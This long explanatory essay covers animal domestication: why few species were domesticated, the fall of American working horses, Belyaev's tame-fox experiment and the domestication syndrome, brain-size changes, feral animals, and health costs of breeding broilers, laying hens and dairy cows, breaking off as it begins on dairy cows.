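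Cheetahs were never domesticated because they would not breed in captivity. Princes prized them for hunting, and one Mughal emperor kept a thousand, but nearly all had to be caught in the wild. There, several brothers chase a female for days, and she may not ovulate without the chase. Zebras were too bad-tempered to domesticate. They bite and don't let go, and they injure more American zookeepers each year than tigers do.

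People in the Near East hunted gazelles for thousands of years, but gazelles panic in a pen and are liable to batter themselves to death against the fence. The last obstacle is social structure. Sheep and horses live in groups with a dominance order, and a human can take the top place. Many antelopes also live in herds, but their males defend territories in the breeding season, so a farmer cannot pen them together.

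Domesticated species could be rare even if most wild species had only one or two faults. If two-thirds of species passed each of the six tests, and passing one made no difference to the chance of passing another, about 9% would pass all six, or 13 species out of 148. This is only an illustration, because the real traits are not independent and nobody has measured the pass rates.

### Useful and manageable

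Diamond's list leaves out usefulness, which both Darwin and Galton had included, but usefulness still plays a part in his argument. Diet and growth rate are obstacles because they affect how much food and time an animal takes to raise, and a keeper will spend more of both on a more valuable animal. Diamond also judges modern attempts at domestication by whether they are profitable. People in Sweden and Russia have ridden moose, milked them and harnessed them to sleds, but he counts the effort as a very limited success because few ranchers have taken it up.

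An animal's usefulness doesn't determine whether people can manage it. The cheetah was useful but not manageable. Zoos in California use a computer program to choose which condors mate, and they control the birds' breeding more strictly than any farmer controls that of cattle, even though condors produce nothing that anyone could sell.

People may domesticate an animal that is hard to manage if it is useful enough. Mink eat meat, bite and live alone, so they would do badly on at least three of Diamond's tests. Fur farmers still domesticated them, because a pelt was worth more than the feed and separate wire cages kept the animals from fighting. Diamond mentions mink, foxes and chinchillas but leaves them out of his count because they are small. Fish farming has added many more species. Atlantic salmon, which Norwegian breeders began selecting in the 1970s, also eat other animals.

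The answer depends on what counts as useful. When Galton travelled in Damaraland, in what is now Namibia, he found that chiefs valued their cattle far more for their stateliness and colour than for their beef, and would hardly sell him an ox at any price. He also guessed that Indian princes first kept elephants as a terrifying spectacle. If a chief's pleasure counts as a use, every animal that anyone wants to keep is useful by definition, and the condition explains nothing. If "useful" means providing food, materials or work, animals did not have to be useful to be kept, since people keep hamsters as pets. But people have seldom kept large animals in great numbers except for food, materials or work.

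### Hindsight and a statistical test

Diamond knew which species people had domesticated before he decided what the others lacked. Econlib (2005) suggests that his reasoning may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think that what happened was bound to happen. Julius Caesar wrote that the aurochs, the huge wild ox from which cattle descend, could not be tamed even if caught as a calf. Someone applying Diamond's list 11,000 years ago might well have rejected the aurochs for its temper and chosen a smaller animal.

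The modern failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Goat herders at Ganj Dareh and elsewhere controlled their animals for centuries before the goats looked any different, whereas colonists in Africa gave up on zebras within decades. Econlib points out that breeding a better zebra would probably take generations, so the investment would not pay, and that people already have something better. Eland, large African antelopes that several countries have tried to farm, compete with cattle that farmers have been improving for 10,000 years. The eland's failure to catch on doesn't show that people without cattle could not have domesticated it.

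Diamond's best reply is that separate peoples domesticated the same species. People in India and in southwest Asia each domesticated the aurochs, and pigs were domesticated separately in China and the west. If almost any large mammal had been suitable, we would expect different peoples to have chosen different animals more often. He also notes that Africans quickly took up Eurasian cattle and sheep, and that Native Americans took up horses, so they had no general objection to keeping livestock. This is good evidence against a cultural explanation, though adopting domesticated horses is much easier than domesticating wild ones.

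*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested some of these traits statistically across 65 species of hoofed mammals, allowing for the fact that related species resemble each other. Species prone to capture myopathy, a condition in which an animal's muscles, including its heart, break down after people chase or handle it, were less likely to have been domesticated. No other trait tested predicted domestication, including body weight, breadth of diet and living in groups. Zebras are prone to capture myopathy and horses are not, possibly because zebras went on living among lions and hyenas while the horse's ancestors faced fewer predators. Plains zebras have much the same social system as horses, so social structure does not explain the difference between them.

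The result fits the high death rate in the largest attempt to domesticate zebras. But the model explained only about 21% of the variation among species, and its scoring is debatable. Steklis and colleagues gave wild species 0, species domesticated from prey or commensals 1, and species that people set out to domesticate 2, reasoning that the last group went through fewer stages. By this measure, a donkey is more domesticable than a sheep. But people had already domesticated sheep and goats by the time they turned to donkeys, and that experience may have helped them domesticate a more difficult animal. The test also left out usefulness, so it cannot show how much usefulness mattered.

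### Working horses in the United States

In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton predicted that as farming spread, people would gradually destroy the species that did not meet his conditions, seeing them as "useless consumers of cultivated produce". He did not discuss what would happen to a domestic animal that stopped being useful. The best-recorded case of this is the American working horse, which some writers now treat as a warning for human workers.

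According to Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes' *The Horse Situation*, the combined number of horses and mules in the country was still rising in 1920, when the census counted 25.2 million. But *Less Horses*, a newspaper item, reports that farm horses had peaked at 21.4 million at the start of 1915 and then fell for 29 straight years. Mules, which did much of the work in the South, peaked ten years after horses, at 5.9 million.

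| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1944 | 12.9 |
| 1954 | 4.1 |
| 1958 | under 3.4 |

By 1954 American farms had about 4.7 million tractors, more than their horses and mules combined. Southeast AgNet (2026) stresses that the change was gradual. Farmers knew how to look after a horse but had to learn to maintain and repair an engine. One great advantage of a tractor was that it used no fuel on days when it did no work, while an idle horse still had to eat.

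Horse numbers fell at first largely because people bred fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reports that only about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old, and only 11% were under four. The fall in births could explain most of the early decline. From 1915 to 1944 the number of farm horses fell by about 3% a year. If a horse lives for around 16 years, about 6% of a steady population die each year and foals replace them. Halving births would therefore reduce the population by about 3% a year, even if nobody killed a horse early.

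In the 1940s, by contrast, the number of horses and mules fell by about 46%, or 6% a year, which is roughly what would happen if nobody bred any foals. The remaining animals were old, so more would have died anyway, but owners probably also sent many to slaughter that could have lived for years. Some of the meat was exported for people to eat, and some went into canned dog food, which an Illinois company had begun making from horsemeat in the 1920s.

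Other owners kept horses they hardly needed. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that most of the remaining work animals did very little. The average horse-drawn machine covered less than half as much land in 1956 as in 1941, and farmers used their animals mainly for light jobs such as planting. Csorba does not say that farmers kept them out of sentiment, and an old horse may have been worth too little to sell. Few of these owners, however, would have had any reason to breed replacements.

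Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point in American horse numbers to the 1970s. Numbers then recovered slowly, to 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms in 2002. Many more live at riding stables and private homes, and the American Horse Council, an industry body, has put the total at around 7 million horses in recent years. Most are kept for riding, showing or racing. Horses had a new use because Americans had become rich enough to keep large animals for pleasure. Even so, the country has only about a third as many horses as its farms alone had in 1915.

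### Lost breeds and male chicks

The heavy breeds that had pulled ploughs benefited less from the recovery. In England, breeders of the Suffolk Punch, one of these breeds, registered only nine foals in 1966. Enthusiasts have kept it going since, but it is still rare.

A breed can also vanish while its species is growing. In 2019 the FAO counted 7,745 surviving livestock breeds that live in only one country and classed 26% of them as at risk of extinction. It had too little information to classify most of the others, so the true share could be much higher. Farmers often end a breed by crossbreeding, without killing more animals than usual. If they inseminate local cows with Holstein semen for a few generations, the village will have as many cattle as before but few of the old breed. The loss matters to farmers who may later need animals that can cope with heat or disease, but it is harder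 to say that it harms any particular cow.

The case of male chicks is different, because hatcheries kill healthy animals that already exist. Farmers used to keep hens for eggs and eat the males. In the twentieth century breeders developed separate lines for eggs and for meat, and a male from a laying line now grows so slowly that his feed costs more than his meat is worth. Hatcheries around the world kill an estimated 7 billion of these chicks a year, usually within a day of hatching, by gassing or grinding them. Germany banned the practice in 2022. The males are still not worth raising, so some hatcheries there now test the eggs and destroy the male ones before they hatch.

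None of Diamond's fourteen species has died out in domestic form, so usefulness has protected species well. It has protected individual animals much less. The egg industry kills male chicks because they cannot lay eggs, even though chickens are the world's most numerous birds and males are no harder to keep than females. A useful species is also secure only while people want what it provides. People kept horses after tractors replaced them because they enjoyed riding, but if something cheaper replaced chicken meat, few people would want broilers as pets.

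## Did domestication make animals less able to live on their own?

Farm animals that people no longer want could still survive if they could find food, avoid predators and raise their young on their own. Biologists have looked for signs that domestication weakened these abilities by studying animals' temperaments, brains and problem-solving. Feral animals provide more direct evidence.

### The Novosibirsk foxes

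In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Novosibirsk, Siberia, to find out what happens when people breed animals only for tameness. He suspected that early keepers had favoured tame animals above all, and that patchy coats, floppy ears and other domestic traits had followed as side effects. He worked with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox farmed for fur. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the first forty years of the experiment, which she led after Belyaev died in 1985.

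Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the pups were seven or eight months old, the team sorted them into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit when handled, those in the middle class tolerated it, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, the team had to add an "elite" class for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

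The team selected foxes only for tameness, and in later years allowed no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females to breed. They did not train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with little human contact, so that differences in tameness would reflect inheritance rather than upbringing. For comparison they used farm foxes not selected for behaviour, and from about 1970 they also bred a line for aggression towards people. To separate the effects of genes and mothering, they gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between vixens of different temperaments. They estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter.

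A heritable share of 35% is enough for fast change when selection is so strict. Breeders predict the change in one generation by multiplying the heritable share of the variation by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females about 1.4. The parents together average about 1.7, and 35% of that is a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After ten generations at this rate, the average pup would be six standard deviations tamer than the average founder, and tamer than practically any founder. Real progress would slow as the variation ran out, but the calculation shows that Belyaev did not need new mutations.

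Elite foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s. Tame pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later, instead of six, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, tame foxes had little more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as the comparison foxes, and the level halved again by about the thirtieth generation. They matured a month earlier and had one more pup per litter on average. White patches appeared between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, though most of the new traits remained rare.

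Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time, and all came back. Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. But they had grown up in cages and had never learned to hunt, so their return is weak evidence about the effects of breeding. In California, red foxes that escaped from ordinary fur farms founded populations that still live wild. Generations in cages had not made those foxes unable to survive on their own, though their breeders had not selected as strictly for tameness.

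### How tameness might change coats and ears

The domestication syndrome is a set of traits that biologists say recur across domesticated mammals, including tameness, patchy coats, floppy ears, shorter muzzles and smaller brains. Darwin noticed the pattern but could not explain it. In *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) proposed that the traits occur together because they depend on the same cells in the embryo.

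These neural crest cells form along the embryo's back and then spread through the body. Some become the inner part of the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline when an animal is frightened. Others become pigment cells, the cartilage of the ears, and parts of the jaws and teeth. Suppose some pups inherit gene variants that cause slightly fewer neural crest cells to reach their destinations. Their adrenal glands will be smaller, so they will react less strongly to people, and a breeder who keeps the calmest pups will favour those variants without knowing it. Fewer pigment cells will also reach the paws, belly and tip of the tail, which are far from the back, so these parts may be white. Ears with too little cartilage will droop.

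Some evidence fits this account. In foxes with a gene called Star, the cells that should become pigment cells arrive about two days late, and white patches may form because the late cells die. People with Waardenburg syndrome, an inherited disorder of neural crest development, often have a white forelock, and many are deaf because the inner ear also needs pigment cells. If Wilkins and colleagues are right, breeding an animal to be calm around people also weakens the fear response it would need around wolves.

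Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept that domestic animals tend to differ from wild ones in tameness, colour, body and brain, but doubt that these changes have a single cause. The hypothesis predicts that the same gene variants affect several of these traits, which nobody has shown directly. Some stretches of chicken DNA seemed to have this effect, but when researchers crossed the birds for more generations, they found that the stretches contained separate variants lying close together. Geneticists have also found signs of selection on neural crest genes in several domestic species, but most of these genes have other functions, and selection may have acted on those instead.

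### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

Wilkins and colleagues described Belyaev's founding foxes as effectively wild, but Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Early attempts to farm foxes had failed because most would not breed in captivity and females often ate their young. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton, who opened their farm in 1887, succeeded by giving the foxes large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. In 1928 the promoter Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms.

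The Canadian breeders had already selected for white markings, and a few of their adult foxes had floppy ears. Belyaev's experiment therefore did not create these traits, though it could have made them more common. Lord and colleagues collected the published figures on how common the traits were.

| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
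| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The difference in ears is tiny. The difference in white patches is large, but in a small breeding population a trait can spread by chance, for example because one very tame male happens to have a white star. If tameness itself caused the patches, the tamest foxes within the line should have had more of them, and nobody had published evidence that they did. The curled tails may simply reflect excitement, since foxes raise their tails when they are excited.

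Skulls also suggest that much of the change came before 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that skull shape differed more between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected foxes on the farm, although the samples were small.

Lord and colleagues also doubt that any species has a consistent syndrome. They compared ten publications that define it and found no trait that appeared in all ten. Many of the supposed traits, such as the short faces of some dogs, are common only in modern breeds, whose breeders deliberately selected for them. *The taming of the neural crest* also reports that most domesticated mammals have only some of the traits, although dogs have them all.

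Zeder, who described the three pathways into domestication, replied that these traits in farmed foxes are not evidence against the syndrome, because the foxes were already partly domesticated. Dominic Wright and colleagues objected that Lord and colleagues had defined the syndrome too narrowly, by requiring selection for tameness to cause all of it. These replies preserve the idea that domestication tends to produce similar changes, but they give less support to Belyaev's explanation, because his foxes can no longer show that selection for tameness started the changes.

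Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, offer another explanation, that domestication changes which traits help animals reproduce. In the wild, males fight for mates or display to them, and females have to time their breeding to the food supply and protect their young from predators. In captivity, keepers choose which males breed and provide food and safety. Large horns or teeth no longer win males more mates, and females that can breed despite the stress of captivity leave more young. If so, different species should change in similar but not identical ways, depending on how they competed and bred in the wild.

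Gleeson and Wilson's best evidence comes from an American experiment in the early twentieth century, in which Helen King and Henry Donaldson bred wild-caught rats for 25 generations. Only six of the first 20 females bred, and nearly all of those neglected or destroyed their litters. Later generations were reliably fertile and had lost their fear of people. Some had patchy coats or stubby tails, although nobody had selected for tameness. Gleeson and Wilson add that even the foxes bred for aggression have some traits of domestication syndrome.

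The rats show that captivity can change animals without anyone planning it, but tameness may still have been a cause. Frightened females bred poorly, so captivity itself probably selected for calmer ones. The aggressive foxes are harder for Belyaev's theory to explain.

Some anthropologists think humans domesticated themselves. In one version, members of early human groups worked together to punish or kill violent men. These men left fewer descendants, so people gradually became less aggressive. Supporters point out that modern humans have smaller faces and lighter brows than earlier humans. The idea often relies on the neural crest hypothesis, which *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* describes as difficult to test directly in human ancestors. *Human Social Evolution* considers the possibility that people instead became better at controlling their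 tempers. If humans did domesticate themselves, they lost little independence, because they still fed and protected themselves.

### Smaller brains

The German zoologist Dieter Kruska spent decades comparing the brains of domestic animals with those of their wild relatives. He calculated how much smaller a domestic animal's brain was than the size expected in a wild relative of the same body weight. The table combines his figures for mammals, which Wilkins and colleagues report, with figures for birds from Johnsson and colleagues.

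| Animal | Reduction in brain size |
|---|---|
| Pig | 35% |
| Turkey | 35% |
| Mink | 20% |
| Horse | 16% |
| Pigeon | 7% |
| Laboratory mouse | none |

The allowance for body weight matters because brains grow more slowly than bodies. *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus* reports that cattle's brain weight rises roughly with body weight to the power of 0.53, so a cow twice as heavy as another should have a brain about 44% heavier. Simply dividing brain weight by body weight would make large breeds appear to have lost brain tissue when they had only gained body weight.

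The answer also depends on which exponent a researcher uses. Suppose a domestic pig weighs twice as much as a wild boar, and their brains weigh the same. With an exponent of 0.53, the pig's brain is 31% smaller than expected for its body weight. With 0.25, which is more typical of adults of a single species, it is only 16% smaller. Farmers have also bred pigs for more meat, and the added muscle may not need much extra brain to control it.

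A more recent comparison of pigs found a smaller difference than Kruska did. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports that wild boars and domestic pigs differed in brain volume by 13%, or by 18% when captive boars and a small island breed were excluded. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Kruska's are adjusted for body weight.

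Researchers also need to compare domestic animals with the right ancestor. Lord and colleagues point out that dogs descend from an extinct wolf population, which may have had smaller bodies and brains than today's wolves. The comparison is easier for cats because their ancestor, the African wildcat, still exists. In 2022 Raffaela Lesch and colleagues measured the space inside the skulls of house cats, African wildcats and European wildcats. House cats had the smallest brain cases for their skull size, and hybrids between house cats and European wildcats fell in between. The team found no sign that domestication had shortened cats' muzzles.

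In 2021, Ana Balcarcel and colleagues compared more than 300 cattle skulls from 71 breeds with 13 skulls of the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle. Allowing for body size, domestic cattle had brains about a quarter smaller. Dairy cattle, which people handle every day, had some of the smallest brains, while bulls bred for fighting, which spend most of their lives on open range, had larger ones. This fits the idea that close human contact favours smaller brains, but fighting cattle also differ from dairy cows in diet, exercise and breeding, so contact may not be the cause.

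Selection for tameness seems to have shrunk the brains of Belyaev's foxes little, if at all. An early study found a reduction of only 2%. In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes and found no reduction in the tame ones. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes, in many of the same regions. The scans show that a fox can become very tame without losing brain volume. They do not show what moving from the wild to a farm does to a brain, because all three groups lived in cages and ate what people gave them.

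Captivity can also affect brain size within one lifetime. *The endangered brain* describes captive guppies and steelhead trout with smaller brains than wild ones, though the brains of dunnarts, small Australian marsupials, had not shrunk after two to seven generations in captivity. Some of the difference in brain size between a sow in a bare pen and a wild boar may therefore be due to living in the pen rather than to domestication.

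Even an inherited reduction in brain size would not prove that an animal had become less intelligent. Brain weight includes supporting cells and the fibres that connect nerve cells, and it does not directly measure how densely nerve cells are packed, as *Comparative cytoarchitectural and proteomic analysis of the primary motor cortex* notes in its study of pigs and wild boars. Parts of the brain can also change by different amounts. In domestic rabbits, for example, the amygdala, which helps to produce fear, is relatively small, but part of the frontal cortex that helps to control fear is relatively large. Such a rabbit may learn as well as a wild one but be slower to run from a fox.

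### Wolves and dogs raised alike

Behavioural tests are a better guide to what animals can do. Wolves and dogs make a good comparison if people rear both by hand, since a wild wolf might fail a test just because it feared the experimenter.

In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Hungary taught hand-reared wolves and pet dogs to get meat by opening a container or pulling a rope, and then made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked back at the person behind them, while the wolves kept trying. In 2015 Monique Udell gave wolves and dogs a solvable task, with two minutes to open a box of sausage. With a person standing by, eight of ten wolves opened the box, but only one of twenty dogs did.

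The Wolf Science Center in Austria raises wolves and dogs in the same way and then keeps each in packs, so the two can be compared more fairly. In 2017, Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues gave an unsolvable task to the center's animals, to pet dogs and to free-ranging dogs. Wolves persisted longest. Among both wolves and dogs, the animals that gave up sooner also looked at people sooner and for longer. The dogs may therefore have looked at people because they had stopped trying, rather than because they relied on people for help. Free-ranging dogs behaved much like pets, so living in a house does not fully explain the dogs' lack of persistence.

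The same group tested whether wolves and dogs could work with their own kind. Two animals had to pull the two ends of a rope at the same time to bring in a tray of food. If only one pulled, the rope slid out. Pairs of wolves succeeded in 100 of 416 attempts, and pairs of dogs in 2 of 472. The dogs understood ropes well enough, but they tended not to approach the food together, perhaps to prevent a fight. When the partner was a human, dogs cooperated about as well as wolves.

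Wolves hunt large animals together, and the whole pack helps feed the pups. Most free-ranging dogs scavenge alone and raise pups with little help, so they have less to gain from teamwork. The experiments therefore suggest that dogs have lost some of the skills wolves need, but they don't show that dogs are unable to live without people.

Wolves have stayed wild without losing the ability to cooperate with people. Well-socialised wolves can learn to follow human signals, and so can some dolphins and seals that have spent years with people. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* concludes from such cases that an animal does not need domesticated ancestors to use human cues skilfully.

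### Feral animals

Feral populations show that many domestic species can live on their own, including pigs in the United States. Australia has between two and six million feral cats, which hunt for themselves in deserts and forests far from any town. Free-roaming horses in the American West can increase by 15% to 20% a year, enough to double a herd in about four or five years.

Dingoes descend from dogs that people took to Australia by boat at least 3,500 years ago, but they live without keepers. They hunt kangaroos, raise their own pups and breed once a year, as wolves do. A village dog in India may roam as freely as a dingo, but it usually depends on human rubbish for food. If the people left, many village dogs would starve.

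Soay sheep can live without people, but their lives can be hard. When people left the Scottish archipelago of St Kilda in 1930, these small, primitive sheep were living on one of its islands, Soay. In 1932, people moved 107 of them to the main island, Hirta, where the population has since reached about 2,000. Nobody feeds them, and they shed their own wool. In bad winters more than half die, mostly of starvation, and the survivors breed until there are too many again. Merinos, by contrast, cannot shed their fleece. In 2021 rescuers in Australia found one that had lived alone for years and was carrying about 35 kilograms of wool.

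Feral animals may also recover some of what their ancestors lost through domestication. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues compared the skulls of wild American mink, farmed mink, and feral mink in Poland descended from fur-farm escapees. The farmed mink had smaller brains for their size than the wild ones, but the feral mink had regained nearly all of the lost brain size within about 50 generations. Kruska had found no such recovery in other feral animals after as many as 40 generations. Mink may be unusual because people have farmed them for only about a century and they may have kept more of the genetic variation needed for larger brains.

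Feral populations make most abandoned animals' chances of survival look better than they are. Biologists study the releases that succeeded, because animals that die soon after release leave no population to study. Many feral animals also live on islands or in countries with few large predators. A species can do well in the wild even if most of the first animals released die, so the success of feral cats doesn't make it safe to abandon a house cat.

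The ability to live without people can vary more within a species than between species. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, feral chickens that descend partly from farm birds roost in trees and raise their own chicks. Broilers have been bred to gain weight so fast that they would have trouble reaching a branch, and few would live long enough to breed. Dingoes give birth in dens, but most bulldogs need a vet to deliver their pups by Caesarean. Broilers and bulldogs almost certainly could not survive without people, though chickens and dogs as species could.

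## Does breeding for human purposes harm the animals bred?

"Harm" here means that a line of animals has become less healthy. Whether breeding can harm an animal that would not otherwise exist is a separate question, known as the non-identity problem. Comparing animals bred intensively for some purpose with similar animals that were not is better evidence of harm than dependence on people. Dependence does not prove poor welfare, because a bulldog that needs a vet to deliver her pups may still be comfortable for most of her life.

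### How selecting one trait changes others

The estimate of how fast Belyaev's foxes could become tamer used the breeder's equation, R = h² × S. R, the response, is the change in the average per generation, h² is the heritability, and S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average.

The heritability of growth in meat chickens is about 0.4, according to *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998). Suppose a flock averages 2,000 grams at five weeks, and the breeder keeps only birds that average 2,300 grams, which is 300 grams above the flock average. Their chicks should average 0.4 × 300, or 120 grams, more than the original flock. The other 180 grams of the parents' advantage came from things like a better place at the feeder, which their chicks do not inherit.

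Selection on one trait also changes any trait that shares genes with it. Geneticists call this a correlated response and calculate it as i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂. Here i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents lie above the average, and h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the two traits are inherited together, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait.

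Suppose a farmer breeds only from the top 20% of cattle for milk, a selection intensity of about 1.4, and ignores how long cows take to conceive again after calving. If the heritability is 0.30 for milk and 0.05 for the delay, the genetic correlation between them is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the delay is 50 days, the delay grows by 1.4 × 0.55 × 0.22 × 0.5 × 50, or about 4 days per generation, where 0.55 and 0.22 are the square roots of the heritabilities. A farmer would hardly notice four days. The delay's low heritability slows the increase, but ten generations would still add about six weeks.

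Two traits can be correlated because one gene affects both, or because separate genes lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. Rauw and colleagues also discuss competition for the body's resources as an explanation. An animal has a limited supply of energy and protein, and what it puts into milk or muscle cannot also go into fighting infection. Natural selection tends to favour whatever division leaves the most descendants. Selecting only for output shifts more resources to output and leaves the animal with less in reserve when it falls ill or the weather turns hot. The traits most likely to suffer are those the breeder does not measure, such as immunity. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for fast growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

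Limited resources cannot explain every harm. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?* notes that output has kept rising with no apparent limit, despite energetic trade-offs. Farmers can give animals richer feed, and breeders can select ones that eat more. But broilers with unlimited feed still die of heart failure, because their hearts and lungs have not kept pace with their muscles.

### Broilers and their parents

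The University of Alberta keeps two flocks of meat chickens, one bred without selection since 1957 and the other since 1978. Researchers there raised 180 chicks from each flock, and 180 commercial Ross 308 chicks from 2005, in the same kind of pen and on the same modern feed.

| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Feed eaten per kilogram gained, to 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.9 kg |
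| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.9 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.7 kg |

Because the birds lived in the same conditions, the differences between them must be mostly genetic. The feed suited the 2005 strain best, which may exaggerate the gap a little, but earlier experiments also indicated that genes accounted for 85% to 90% of the increase in broiler growth.

Weight alone does not show whether a bird is healthy, but Rauw and colleagues report an earlier comparison that did record health, between a 1991 commercial strain and a line kept unselected since 1957. By six weeks, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the unselected birds. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage at the top of the shin bone fails to harden properly, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the unselected ones. The two lines did not descend from the same stock, so some of the difference may have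 existed before the selection.

Old bones show how recent the change is. In *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (2018), Bennett, Thomas and colleagues compared modern broilers with 486 chicken leg bones from 74 sites in London. From Roman times until about 1340, London's chickens were about the size of red junglefowl. They grew larger over the next three centuries and then changed little until 1900. At about six weeks old, a modern broiler has leg bones three times as wide and twice as long as a junglefowl's. Archaeologists have never reported tibial dyschondroplasia in a chicken, although poorly hardened bones from young birds may not survive well in the ground. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study in which delaying slaughter from five weeks to nine raised mortality sevenfold, so early slaughter hides some of the damage.

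Lameness is common in broiler flocks. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that, of 51,000 British broilers, 27.6% walked poorly at about 40 days old and 3.3% could hardly walk. The risk varied with the birds' genetic strain, crowding and hours of darkness. In an earlier experiment, T. C. Danbury and colleagues let broilers choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds, and the lamest ate the most, which suggests that lameness is painful.

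Fast growth seems to impair birds' walking independently of their weight. *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance* (2025) compared a strain that gained 83 grams a day with two that gained 50 and 44. The fast-growing birds walked worse than the others even at the same body weight.

The broilers' parents carry the same genes for appetite and growth but have to live for more than a year. If they eat freely they become obese, fall ill and breed badly, so farmers ration their feed. *Effects of different feeding strategies on behavior and performance* reports that to keep young breeding birds at a target weight, researchers had to cut their feed by 1% for the 1957 strain, 43% for the 1978 strain, 70% for one from 1995 and 75% for one from 2015. Some farms feed the birds only every other day, as *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* describes.

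The rationed birds peck at empty feeders and drinkers, and *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports that physiological signs of stress rise with the severity of the restriction. Breeding for faster growth has largely meant breeding for greater appetite. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers force-fed day-old chicks. Chicks from a lightweight line could take 150% more food than they chose to eat, but chicks from a heavy line could take no more, apparently because they already ate to capacity. Better housing cannot solve this, because a bird with these genes will be either hungry or overweight. Slower-growing strains need less rationing, and some may need none.

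### Laying hens

The keel is the ridge of the breastbone to which a bird's flight muscles attach. Hildebrand, Neukirchen and colleagues (2026), in *Keel bone damage and associated physiological parameters in traditional chicken breeds*, kept 12 hens of each of four types in similar housing with outdoor runs and X-rayed them repeatedly until they were 72 weeks old. About 90% of the hens from the two commercial hybrids broke their keels, compared with 9% of the American Leghorns and none of the Rhode Island Reds. People have bred both of these traditional breeds for their eggs for more than a century.

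There was only one group of each type, and eight of the 48 hens were lost, mostly to predators, so something peculiar to one pen could have affected the result. But *Comparison of keel bone traits, eggshell production, and physiological parameters* found a similar pattern in other small groups, with fractures in 42% of hybrid hens and in none of the hens from two types that lay few eggs.

Laying eggs appears to be a large part of why hens get fractures. Hildebrand and colleagues cite an experiment in which preventing hens from laying cut their risk of a fracture by 80%. Eggshells and bones both need calcium. Modern hens start to lay at around 18 to 20 weeks, but the keel may not harden fully until 25 to 40 weeks, so a young hen makes shells while her keel is still partly cartilage.

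Housing affects the risk too. Hens break their keels more often in aviaries, where they can fall from perches or fly into them, than in conventional cages. More freedom to move may therefore expose a weakness that came from breeding, so a system that suits a traditional hen may injure a modern one. This doesn't show that cages are better for hens, since they can do little in them.

Breeders could select against keel bone fractures, but progress would be slow. Duenk, Bovenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic analysis of keel bone fractures in laying hens*, X-rayed 1,060 hens at 30 weeks and estimated the heritability of fracture severity at 0.08, or 0.22 after a mathematical adjustment for the few hens with very bad scores. One stretch of DNA linked to fractures lies close to regions linked to egg production and the age at which hens mature. Selecting against fractures might therefore delay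 or reduce laying.

### Dairy cows

In the first weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow puts more energy into her milk than she can get from her food, and makes up the difference from body fat. This energy deficit can suppress the hormones that control ovulation, or the behaviour that shows a farmer she is ready to mate.

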